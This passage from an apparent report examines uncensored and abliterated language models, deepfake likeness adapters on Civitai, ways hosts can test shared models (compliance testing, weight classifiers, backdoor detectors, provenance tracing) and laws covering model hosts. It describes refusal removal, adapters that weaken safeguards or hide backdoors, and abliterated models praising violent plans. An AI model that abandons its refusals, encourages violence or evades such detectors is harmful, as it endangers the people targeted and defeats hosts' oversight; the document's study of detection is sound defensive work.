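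Sokhansanj suggests that developers let people adjust a model to their own or their community's values, so that fewer turn to fully uncensored models. This compromise would treat the demand for uncensored models as a demand for personalization. It would probably satisfy many fiction writers, but not people who object to any company setting limits.

The case against access starts from the fact that nobody can monitor how people use a model at home, and almost all use of modified models appears to be local. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service for accessing hosted models.

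Evidence of serious harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the abliteration tool to someone planning scam calls. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models, some with instructions for building a free alternative to paid criminal chatbots. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 1,643 GitHub programs that use uncensored models, and it labeled 25% explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its accuracy. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 such programs by hand and considered most of them benign. They found 14 made for malicious purposes, all of which they classed as adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler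 and produces toxic speeches.

Hunter worries most that abliterated models could encourage people who are planning violence. In demonstrations, some of these models responded to violent plans with enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further. Defenders of access often compare the models to search engines, a comparison that fits requests for facts much better than long conversations in which the model praises the plan.

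Researchers and police could still benefit from these models without anonymous downloads. A host could ask them to apply for access, and most would accept the delay. Adults who want to keep their fiction private would lose more, and criminals could still look for a copy elsewhere.

### Hugging Face's content rules

Hugging Face has a content policy and moderators who can remove uploads. According to Lin and colleagues, publishing uncensored models violates the policy, but the company doesn't check for them before publication and acts only on user reports. In practice, Hugging Face doesn't seem to remove models just because they don't refuse requests, since thousands have names that advertise this.

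According to NPR, the International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, says that hosts such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". An abliterated general-purpose model is hard to judge by that standard because its maker removed the refusals but did not train it for any particular harm. Safety researchers and scammers can use the same file.

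Another measure is a "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, which Lin and colleagues found on 1,916 (about 17%) of the models they collected. They interpret it as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a violation. But the models were still on the site, so the label served only as a warning to visitors.

One of the three largest copying accounts in 10a Labs' data, with 936 compressed models, was no longer on Hugging Face after data collection ended. 10a Labs doesn't give the reason, and the account's owner may have deleted it. 10a Labs says the models remain available in other people's copies but doesn't report how many of the 936 it found elsewhere.

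Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and five other hosts. Two smaller hosts, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to use them to improve their services. The paper mentions no such promise from Hugging Face. The researchers want hosts to look for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for reports, and their own program shows that hosts could do this using only public descriptions. The program would catch fewer models if makers described them more blandly, as some builders of rule-breaking GPTs did.

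Some developers require people to log in before downloading a model from Hugging Face. Sokhansanj points out that a third party can upload a copy to the same site without that requirement.

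## Image adapters of real people and the rules at Civitai

An image adapter that reproduces one person's face works equally well for anyone who loads it, whereas an adapter trained on one person's movie tags is of little use to a stranger. Users of Civitai, a US site for sharing image-generating models, published tens of thousands of these *likeness adapters* before the site banned them in May 2025. Civitai had about 3 million registered users by November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*).

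### What a likeness adapter adds to an image model

Image models turn a written description into a picture. They can draw a woman in a red coat, but they can draw a particular woman only if their training data included enough pictures of her. A likeness adapter lets the model draw a person it hasn't learned to draw. Most people have posted enough photographs online for someone to make one. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), found that many makers had used as few as 20.

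Researchers also call this "personalization", but in a different sense. Tan and colleagues' adapters learned the habits of the person who would use them, while a likeness adapter learns the appearance of somebody who is usually neither its maker nor its user. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) use the word in this second sense in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They analysed more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from Civitai and describe a disproportionate rise in sexual content and deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), particularly of women.

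The person who runs the adapter gets the picture they wanted, but the person in it did not agree to it and may not know it exists. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists psychological, financial and reputational harm to people depicted in fake intimate images, and some of them withdraw from life online. Making and sharing a sexual image of a real person can be enough to cause harm, whereas most of the harm from a text model that no longer refuses requests depends on what the user does with the answer.

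A likeness adapter also unlocks a model differently from abliteration. An open image model on a home computer may have no filter to get past, so the adapter mainly adds an ability the model lacked. To measure how much ability the adapter adds, a tester would have to generate pictures and count how many show a recognisable person. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any, to avoid making more deepfakes.

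### Almost 35,000 adapters and models

They relied instead on uploaders' tags. Civitai let uploaders tag a model "Celebrity", and an initial check showed that the tag almost always meant a photorealistic likeness of a real person. By December 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Of these models, 80% also had a LoRA tag.

That is about 433 downloads per model. The 100 most popular models had roughly 1.4 million downloads in total, and the rest still averaged about 390 each. The study gives no median, and a typical model may have had far fewer, but the totals are too high to come only from makers testing their own files.

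Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Nearly half depicted people in film and television, followed by musicians, adult film performers and internet personalities. Further down the list, the subjects were less famous. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

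For a second count, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. Stable Diffusion and Flux are two popular families of open image models. The researchers left out rarely downloaded models and, on Civitai, kept only LoRA adapters. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and labelled by hand those that depicted a real person.

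| Models depicting a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of these models depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and that December 44% of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample were likenesses. The researchers think Flux made convincing likenesses easier to produce.

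Names and tags are weaker evidence of how people used the models. In the second count, only about one in eight likeness models also had a name that pointed to sexual content, usually because the person depicted worked in adult films. In the first count, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such words out, so the share of models meant for making these images is probably higher than these figures. Some of the other models may have been for fan art or parody.

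The study also missed adapters that people kept to themselves or shared in private groups. An adapter of a former partner or a classmate is more likely to be kept or shared that way than posted under a "Celebrity" tag, so this method is worst at finding adapters of the people with the least public protection.

### Making likenesses for other people

The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of these accounts (1,397) had uploaded only one model, which fits the idea that people make an adapter for private use and then share it. But those accounts supplied only 4% of the models. The others averaged more than 23 each, and one had uploaded 975. The largest uploaders were almost certainly making adapters for other people to use, because they had uploaded far more than anyone would need for personal use.

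Civitai users can tip each other in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs about a dollar per thousand. All the likeness models together had received only about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model.

Civitai also let users pay for custom models through "bounties", public requests with a reward in Buzz for the best entry. The technology news site 404 Media soon found a bounty for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online, which it reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*.

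Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for a LoRA adapter and 1,475 were for images, so most customers wanted a reusable tool. GPT-4.1 sorted the requests by theme, and a person checked every one it marked as involving a real person. That left 323 requests for likenesses, including 289 for likenesses of women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but a customer who requests an adapter without mentioning sex can still use it to make sexual images.

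In three of the 323 cases, the customer claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the customer replied that the photographs were of his wife. Nobody could check these claims. Even if they were all true, very few of the 323 customers were asking for a model of themselves, and whoever built the adapter was making it for someone else from the start.

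### Civitai's rules before the ban

Civitai's early rules allowed models of real people but not sexual images made with them. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported that the site also hosted pornographic models, which users could combine with the models of real people to make such images.

Hawkins and colleagues found the same gap in Civitai's written policy. The policy prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context" but applied to what visitors could see on the site. An adapter with a modest cover picture complied, even if its maker wrote in the description that it was trained on sexual images. People could ask Civitai to remove their likeness, but they first had to find out it was there.

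Civitai did enforce some rules well. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized to make child sexual abuse material.

Civitai also added a restriction that applied only to its own image generator, which runs shared models on hosted computers. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai blocked requests that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms.

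In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people but did not remove the old ones. Some, including sexual ones, were still visible when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. Civitai also had a notice for requests involving real people that limited the images to non-sexual, non-commercial ones and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual likeness requests but only 58% of the sexual ones.

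### Payment companies and the 2025 ban

Civitai sells Buzz and memberships, so it needs payment processors. Civitai says that in January 2025 its processors told it to remove all sexual content or lose their services. The site tried smaller concessions first. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes one round, in which the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people, and made those likenesses harder to find.

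The concessions did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. On May 20, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday. On May 22, it added an update saying the processor had withdrawn a day early, and it banned all likenesses of real people the same day.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban on depicting real people to both celebrities and private individuals, and to harmless pictures as well as sexual ones. The ban also covered fan art of a film character if the picture showed the actor's face. Uploaders could still access their own files for a short time before Civitai removed them.

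The announcement gives both legal and financial reasons. The US had adopted the Take It Down Act, on intimate images, that same week, and the EU's AI Act has provisions on deepfakes. Civitai also said that the removal was a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies, and that it had to finish within the week. This requirement therefore explains the timing much better than the laws do. It may also explain why the ban came in 2025 and not earlier, since journalists had been reporting on the same models for well over a year.

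A total ban is harsher than the old rule but easier to apply, because moderators only have to decide whether an adapter depicts a real person, rather than guess what someone will do with it. Fans and satirists lose a legitimate use. Civitai acknowledged that it saw value in likeness models and said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of them to return.

The ban did not settle the dispute over payments. After nine months of talks, the company developed Civitai Green, a version of the site without sexual content, for people who wanted to pay by card. In April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, the site split into civitai.com for general audiences and civitai.red for mature content.

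The weekly updates from October 24 to November 20, 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), mention neither a return of real-person models nor a consent check. They do include a new way to commission an adapter, in which a customer hires a creator directly and Civitai holds the Buzz until the customer accepts the work. If these orders are less public than bounties were, outsiders will find it harder to check whether the ban is working. The notes also describe a feature that lets a model have a different title, description and cover on each of the two sites. Researchers who judge models by their listings, as Hawkins and colleagues did, would now have to read both listings.

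### Where the models went

Civitai did not say in its announcement how many models it would remove, but the announcement gave people time to save them. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported that users were already archiving models and that downloaded files would still run on their own computers. He also noted that moderators would struggle to recognise adapters of private people.

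404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gives the clearest count of the models that survived the ban. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models from Civitai and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The true share is probably nearer a tenth, because uploaders were adding almost 2,400 likeness models a month by the end of 2024 and the ban came five months later. But if users saved the popular models first, they may have kept a much larger share of what people used.

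Hugging Face's written policy was stricter than Civitai's had been, because it already prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues still found 197 likeness models there in 2024, though their search was too narrow to measure the increase since then. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found dozens of models on the site that were openly labeled in their file names as being for pornographic images of female celebrities.

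Models displaced from Civitai soon lost another destination, the rival site Tensor.Art, which had a tool for importing them. In July 2025 Tensor.Art disabled the tool and restricted both pornography and celebrity likenesses, measures it called temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes these changes to similar pressure from payment processors. Tensor.Art told its users that the import tool had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai. Payment companies can thus also put pressure on a new host of displaced models, provided that the host depends on those companies.

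The ban probably reduced casual use, because a person who could once find a likeness by searching Civitai for a name now has to know about an archive. The size of the reduction is unknown, since nobody has published a comparison of downloads across all the hosts before and after the ban.

Newer tools may also make likeness adapters less necessary. An image-editing model can alter a single photograph without further training. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a test by the European nonprofit AI Forensics in which seven of the nine most popular editing tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman on request. AI Forensics also set up its own editing pages on the site to see what visitors would ask for. Its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualize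 a person. People with that aim can use a general editing tool instead of an adapter of one person's face, and a ban on likeness adapters does not affect such tools.

### How language models differ

A host can often identify a likeness adapter from its listing, because an adapter of a famous person is hard to advertise without the person's name or picture. Hawkins and colleagues labelled thousands of models from their listings without running any. Many language adapters on Hugging Face that weaken refusals also have titles that make this clear. But if the maker calls such an adapter a writing assistant, neither its name nor a sample of its ordinary answers will reveal that it weakens refusals.

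Consent is also simpler for faces. A host can require proof that the person depicted agreed, and someone who did not agree has a strong reason to complain. No particular person can give or withhold consent for a language model that answers questions about fraud.

Removing a listing has the same limit in both cases, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

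## Checking a shared file before others use it

If an uploaded adapter is described as a writing assistant, the host can check that description by sending disallowed requests to the adapted model, examining the adapter's weights, or tracing which base model the file came from. These checks take more work than reading the listing, and each misses some problems.

### Reading the text and description

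A reviewer can read most of the configuration of a custom assistant, skill or character card and judge whether any of it breaks a rule. OpenAI's plugin review includes such a check, but this kind of check can miss harmless-looking text that makes a model more compliant.

A reviewer checking an adapter has only the uploader's account of what the weights do. For the UK AI Security Institute study *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues collected the descriptions and training records of 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting platform. Only 21% came with a detailed training record. Another 45% came with little more than the base model, the length of the training and one word that activates the adapter. Most of the difference comes from the training software, so a sparse record is not a sign of bad intent. But an uploader can also write a false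 description.

### Putting disallowed requests to the model

In a behavioural check, the host sends the same disallowed requests to the base model with and without the configuration and measures how much the configuration increases compliance. The host then has to decide whether the difference could be chance. Suppose the base model complies with 20 of 200 disallowed requests (10%) and the configuration raises this to 30 (15%). Even if the configuration had no effect, the two rates would differ by up to about six percentage points in either direction 95% of the time, so this five-point increase could be chance.

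A standard formula gives the number of requests needed in each run, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two compliance rates:

*n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The host needs about 683 requests to detect the rise, calculated as 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025. The factor of 7.85 is chosen so that the host has an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 2.5% chance of flagging a configuration that changes nothing. Detecting a rise half as large would take nearly four times as many requests.

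Both runs use the same requests, so the host can test fewer of them by comparing the two responses to each one. If 7% of the requests went from refusal to compliance and 2% went the other way, about 280 requests would be enough.

False alarms are a bigger problem when few uploads are harmful. Suppose 10,000 people each upload a configuration, and 100 of these are harmful, each raising compliance by five points. The host tests every configuration once, then retests the flagged ones with new requests.

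| Invented example | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the first test | 80 | 248 |
| Flagged again by the second test | 64 | 6 |

After the first test, only 24% of the flagged configurations are harmful. If harmful uploads were as rare as the misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues counted (0.27%), the share would be 8%. The second test raises the share from 24% to 91%, but the host now misses 36 of the 100 harmful configurations. Retesting removes only false alarms caused by chance. A novelist's assistant that does write more violent scenes will fail both tests, so someone has to read its answers to judge whether they are harmful.

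Real detection rates can be much lower than 80%. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an AI auditor on eight language models that had become harmful through further training and five that had not. When the auditor could only run a fixed test of 330 disallowed requests, it caught the harmful models in 19.4% of its audits, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among the 10,000 uploads in the example, it would catch 19 harmful configurations and raise 99 false alarms. The auditor's best detection rate at the same false alarm rate was 56.2%, when it could also read the training data, question the model as it was before and after training, and design its own tests.

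Egler and colleagues chose harmful models that are hard to catch, so a fixed test would probably do better on adapters whose makers don't try to hide the harm. The 1% false alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of the five harmless models. A site that only stores finished files may not match the 56.2% detection rate, since it often has no access to the training data.

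### Inspecting an adapter's weights

Sometimes a host can't check an adapter by looking at its outputs. In the US and several other jurisdictions, generating child sexual abuse material is illegal, even as a test, so researchers have looked for ways to recognise adapters made for this purpose without generating any images.

Africa and colleagues read the weights directly. In the earlier example of a LoRA adapter, *B* was the column (1, 2, 0) and *A* was the row (3, 0, 1), so every column of their product is a multiple of (1, 2, 0). Doubling the adapter's strength doubles the numbers but leaves this direction the same. A real adapter adds several directions at once, and the method uses the strongest:

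1. Multiply *B* and *A* at each of a chosen set of layers, and find the strongest direction in each product.
2. Join the directions into one long list, which has 12,480 numbers for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5.
3. Give the list to a simple classifier that has learned from adapters with known subjects. It returns a probability for each subject.

The researchers tested whether the classifier could tell apart adapters trained on harmless pictures of the faces of children, young people and adults. They trained no harmful adapters. The classifier scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They also ran it on 627 harmless adapters of other subjects, such as birds and textures, and it didn't assign any of them to an age group with more than 70% confidence. The false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or some 300 adapters in a collection the size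 of their survey.

Apparent age is only a substitute for the real target, adapters that combine children with sexual content, so the result does not show how well the method would find them. Each base model also needs its own classifier. The researchers found two moderately effective ways to evade the method and withheld the details.

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) tested a different method on real harmful adapters, which they accessed through authorised organisations. They loaded each adapter into its base model, fed the model random noise, and recorded its internal activity without producing an image. The method detected all 126 adapters made for child sexual abuse material, across three base models. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters on two of the models and 4.2% on the third. If 1% of uploads were harmful, a 4.2% rate would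 produce about four false alarms for every harmful adapter. One of the three models had only 18 harmful adapters to test, so catching all of them is still compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 15%.

In a separate test on adult content, Suriyakumar and colleagues changed the adapters' weights without changing how the adapters behaved. Another detector that relied on raw weights became clearly less accurate, while theirs did not. But their method checks one adapter at a time, so it would miss two adapters that are harmful only together.

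Weakened refusals may be harder to recognise than a subject such as a child's face. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a small Llama model. With adapters trained to make it less safe, the model complied with an average of 26.6% of 330 disallowed requests, compared with 11.2% with ordinary adapters. A classifier given only the weights separated the safe and unsafe adapters perfectly, but the test included only 11 adapters.

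The detector then failed completely on adapters made by another method, rating every one as safer than the unsafe adapters it had learned to recognise. Missing these adapters mattered little, because they had stopped the model from writing coherent text. Even so, a host can't assume that a detector will work on adapters made in a way its developers didn't try.

Other detectors look for *backdoors*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and correctly sorted 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three model families. An earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024), was 98.33% to 100% accurate on adapters for Llama 2.

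Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made all the adapters themselves and used 500 labelled examples per family to set up the detector. They did not test it against adapter makers who know about it and try to evade it. The detector is also designed to find backdoors rather than unlocking. An adapter that openly removes refusals needs no trigger, so a backdoor detector might well pass it.

### Tracing a file's base model

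A behavioural check must compare the shared file with the right base model. A host that removes a harmful model may also want to find others derived from it. In Africa and colleagues' survey, listings named the base model's family for 98% of adapters. A merged language model runs without the original, so its maker can more easily leave out the base model's name or give a false one.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, trace a model's parent from its answers alone:

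1. Send the same short, random prompts to the uploaded model and the suspected parent. Avoid phrases such as "To be or not to", which most models would complete the same way.
2. Compare the first word or word fragment that each model produces, and calculate how often they match.
3. Compare the uploaded model with several unrelated models in the same way.
4. Conclude that the upload derives from the suspected parent only if it matches that model significantly more often than it matches any of the unrelated ones.

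If an upload matched the suspected parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and matched no unrelated model on more than 350, that would be strong evidence that it descends from the parent. Matching the parent on only 360 would not be strong evidence.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80–90% of the true links, and 90–95% of the links it found were correct. The largest of these models had four billion weights, which is small by current standards. The test can fail if the maker has retrained the model heavily or disguised its origin, or if the unrelated models are poorly chosen. A match also doesn't show whether the refusals survived, so the host still has to run the behavioural check.

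### Which hosts run these checks

The clearest examples of behavioural testing come from companies that train customers' models on their own servers. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as hate and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from the time of GPT-4o, describes a check of the training data followed by simulated conversations with the finished model. Both companies limit the finished model's harmful answers rather than the increase over the base model. The customer has no copy of the weights, so a blocked model never runs.

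These checks miss some harmful models and fail some harmless ones. All eight harmful models that Egler and colleagues studied had got past OpenAI's existing defences. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer training a model to plan data analyses reported that a dataset that had earlier produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users.

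According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through a malware scanner each time somebody changes a repository, and warns visitors about unsafe files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes an additional tool, from the security company JFrog, that looks for malicious code inside model files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the company uploaded a malicious file to a test repository and the scanners did not detect it. Even a perfect malware scanner would pass an abliterated model, because its changed weights contain no malicious code. Hugging Face relies on user reports for content that breaks its rules.

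Civitai also depends on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful models, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. It has modified its own image generator to stop it from producing child sexual abuse material, but this change does not screen the adapters people upload.

### Recipients who do not know what a file does

Some people download a file because it removes refusals. Others want help with legal documents or a particular writing style and don't know that the file affects refusals. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that people readily try adapters from makers with no reputation because a shared adapter gives them a personalized model with almost no effort. People would be more cautious about a complete model from an unknown maker. An adapter that does its advertised job well gives people a reason to download it, and when it runs on a home computer, nothing stops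 it from misbehaving. Research has shown that an adapter can weaken safeguards while appearing useful, and that some adapters weaken them only when combined with others.

The maker of an adapter may not know that it complies with harmful requests. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compared adapters trained only on a specialist subject with otherwise identical ones also trained on examples of safe behaviour. Across seven base models, the adapters without safety examples complied with harmful requests 69.8% of the time, and those with them complied 1.4% of the time. The 69.8% is not an increase over the base models, which had not been trained to refuse. But someone who downloads an adapter trained without safety examples would be wrong to assume that it includes the usual safeguards, even though its maker did nothing malicious.

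The paper proposes a way to repair finished adapters. The method uses pairs of adapters that differ only in safety training to learn how to turn an unsafe adapter into a safe one. A host could offer this repair to makers who have never thought about refusals.

A simpler option would be to show the measured increase in compliance on the listing. This would help someone who wants a legal assistant without weakened safeguards, but it would also help people looking for an unlocked model to find one. Hugging Face's malware warnings don't have this drawback, since hardly anyone wants to download malware. However, visitors may assume that a model without a warning is safe in every respect.

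### Editing an adapter before release

A host can also change the file. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAShield*, designed a service for people who share an image adapter, such as one of their own face, and don't want others to make harmful pictures with it. The owner names an unwanted concept, such as nudity, before the adapter goes public. The host then does the following:

1. It asks a language model for words with similar and opposite meanings, so that the edit covers more than one word.
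2. It adjusts the adapter so that a prompt with an unwanted word has the effect of a harmless one, while keeping the weights as close as possible to the originals.
3. It compresses the result back to the size of an ordinary adapter and publishes only this version.

The edit takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 GB of memory, and the host doesn't need the owner's pictures. At that speed, one graphics card could process 100,000 adapters in just over two weeks. In one test, where prompts asked for nudity, a detector's nudity score fell from 0.63 to 0.02. In five other tests, scores fell from between 0.28 and 0.74 to between 0.06 and 0.13. The edit changed pictures from ordinary prompts less than generating them again from a different random starting point would have.

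Chen and colleagues also combined the edited adapter with each of five popular adapters from Civitai, and the nudity score stayed at 0.08 or below. Three of the five combinations scored 0.10 or less even with the unedited adapter, so the edit had little room to lower those scores. The hardest case was an adapter for adjusting people's clothes, where the edit lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.08.

LoRAShield protects an owner who shares an adapter in good faith. It offers much less protection against an uploader who wants the harmful pictures, because that person has the original file and can publish it on another site. It also does much less for people whose photographs someone else used to make an adapter, because the people pictured don't own the file.

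### What changes after publication

A check applies only to the version the host examined. On Hugging Face, the owner of a repository can replace a file or rewrite its description at any time. The site already scans for malware after each change and could run a behavioural check then too, though this would take far more computation.

When OpenAI moves a GPT to a newer model, the configuration stays the same but the old compliance rate no longer applies, so the host has to repeat the test with and without the configuration. Models that customers trained through OpenAI's service don't have this problem, because they stay on their original base model until OpenAI withdraws it.

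Detectors can also stop working when the model they monitor is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested a detector that flags harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. The researchers set it up on one version of the model, then updated that model with small adapters. The detector's errors were largest after the shortest training, only 25 steps, so a host can't assume that a minor update is harmless. Updates meant to make the model safer damaged the detector more than a general update did, possibly because they made harmless prompts look more like harmful ones to it.

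If a host discovers a problem only after publication, it can remove the listing and look for copies on its own site. Comparing the files' contents will find exact copies but miss compressed ones, because compression changes the numbers in the file. A classifier that examines the weights may still recognize a compressed copy. When Africa and colleagues compressed their test adapters to four bits per number, their classifier's score barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.990. A host could use such a classifier on a file that somebody re-uploads under a new name, but it can't check a copy on a private disk.

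## Laws and outside pressure on the hosts

If a stranger downloads the crime novelist's configuration and uses it to write threats to a neighbour, four parties have played a part: the novelist who made the configuration, the host that listed it, the developer of the base model, and the stranger.

The stranger is the easiest to blame, because threatening somebody is a crime whatever the tool. But if the model ran on a home computer, police may learn what the stranger was doing only after the threat arrives. The novelist meant no harm, and may have published under a pseudonym from another country. The developer trained the model to refuse, and somebody else undid that training. The host may know little about any single file, but it is usually a registered company with an address, so regulators can find it.

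Hosts try to shift responsibility to uploaders by contract. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) make uploaders "solely responsible" for what they post and require them to cover the company's costs if that content leads to a legal claim. Anyone who makes a repository public also gives other users an irrevocable licence to use and redistribute its contents through the site, so a maker can delete the original but can't withdraw that permission. These terms divide costs between the host and the uploader, but they don't stop a regulator or a victim from pursuing the host.

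In a letter of July 30, 2026, US Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what the company, the operator of a hosted tool and the model's developer each do to prevent misuse (Joint Economic Committee of Congress, 2026). The letter set a deadline of August 20 but could not compel an answer.

Lawmakers have chosen different parties:

| Law | Whom it reaches | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI | The company running the service | The chat service, including its characters |
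| EU duties for general-purpose models | Developers, and makers of very large modifications | Models, but hardly any adapters and no text files |
| EU ban on intimate-image systems | Providers and professional users | Systems that produce the images |
| UK bill on child abuse image tools | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies one | The tool itself, including an adapter |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish images, and platforms | Images and videos, whatever tool made them |
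| US state chatbot laws | Mostly the chatbot's operator | How the chatbot treats its users |
| Australia's industry standard | Online services, including model hosts | The host's rules and how it enforces them |

### China's rules and the withdrawn characters

Five Chinese government bodies published the Interim Measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The Measures took effect on July 15. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover AI that simulates a human personality and way of communicating in continuous emotional interaction with users, and forbid content that could encourage minors to behave unsafely.

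Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the Measures hold providers liable. The company running the chat therefore has to answer for a character even if a user wrote it. A character card on somebody's own computer is not a service, so the Measures don't seem to cover it. The Measures also deal mainly with emotional harm, so a model that calmly helps with fraud falls under other Chinese rules.

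On July 4, Alibaba and ByteDance told users of their assistants, Qwen and Doubao, that they would remove customizable characters on the day the Measures took effect. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), people also used these characters for language learning and writing practice. Alibaba shut down its feature immediately. ByteDance gave users until October 15 to move their characters to another of its apps, Maoxiang, before deleting them.

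The Measures evidently don't ban characters outright, since ByteDance kept offering them in Maoxiang. The companies may have decided that the feature wasn't worth the legal risk in a general assistant. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, and its users had already created over eight million characters by May 2024. The companies withdrew the whole feature, which removed private, harmless characters along with any harmful shared ones.

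Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes how this affected some users. Li, a 24-year-old student, had talked for more than five hours a day with a character from the video game *Genshin Impact* and said he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She compared losing him to a breakup. Another user, Chen, had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend, uploaded recordings of his voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with the character. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither replacement felt the same.

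Chen's story also supports the regulators' concern, since she became addicted to the chats and they made her cling to the relationship. Sixth Tone interviewed people who were unusually attached to their characters, so the article can't show how common either experience was. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told the outlet that improving regulation would be better than outright bans, and that platforms should let users save memories, move characters and mourn them.

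### How the EU treats people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that when a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the developer is the provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't take on these duties for other people's models. As a host, it has separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content and can make them liable if they knowingly leave it up.

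Somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's rough test for this compares *training compute*, the number of calculations used in training:

*compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model*

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of *tokens* (words or word fragments) in the training text. Suppose that a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and a user then trains an adapter for it on 10 million tokens:

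- The original took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations.
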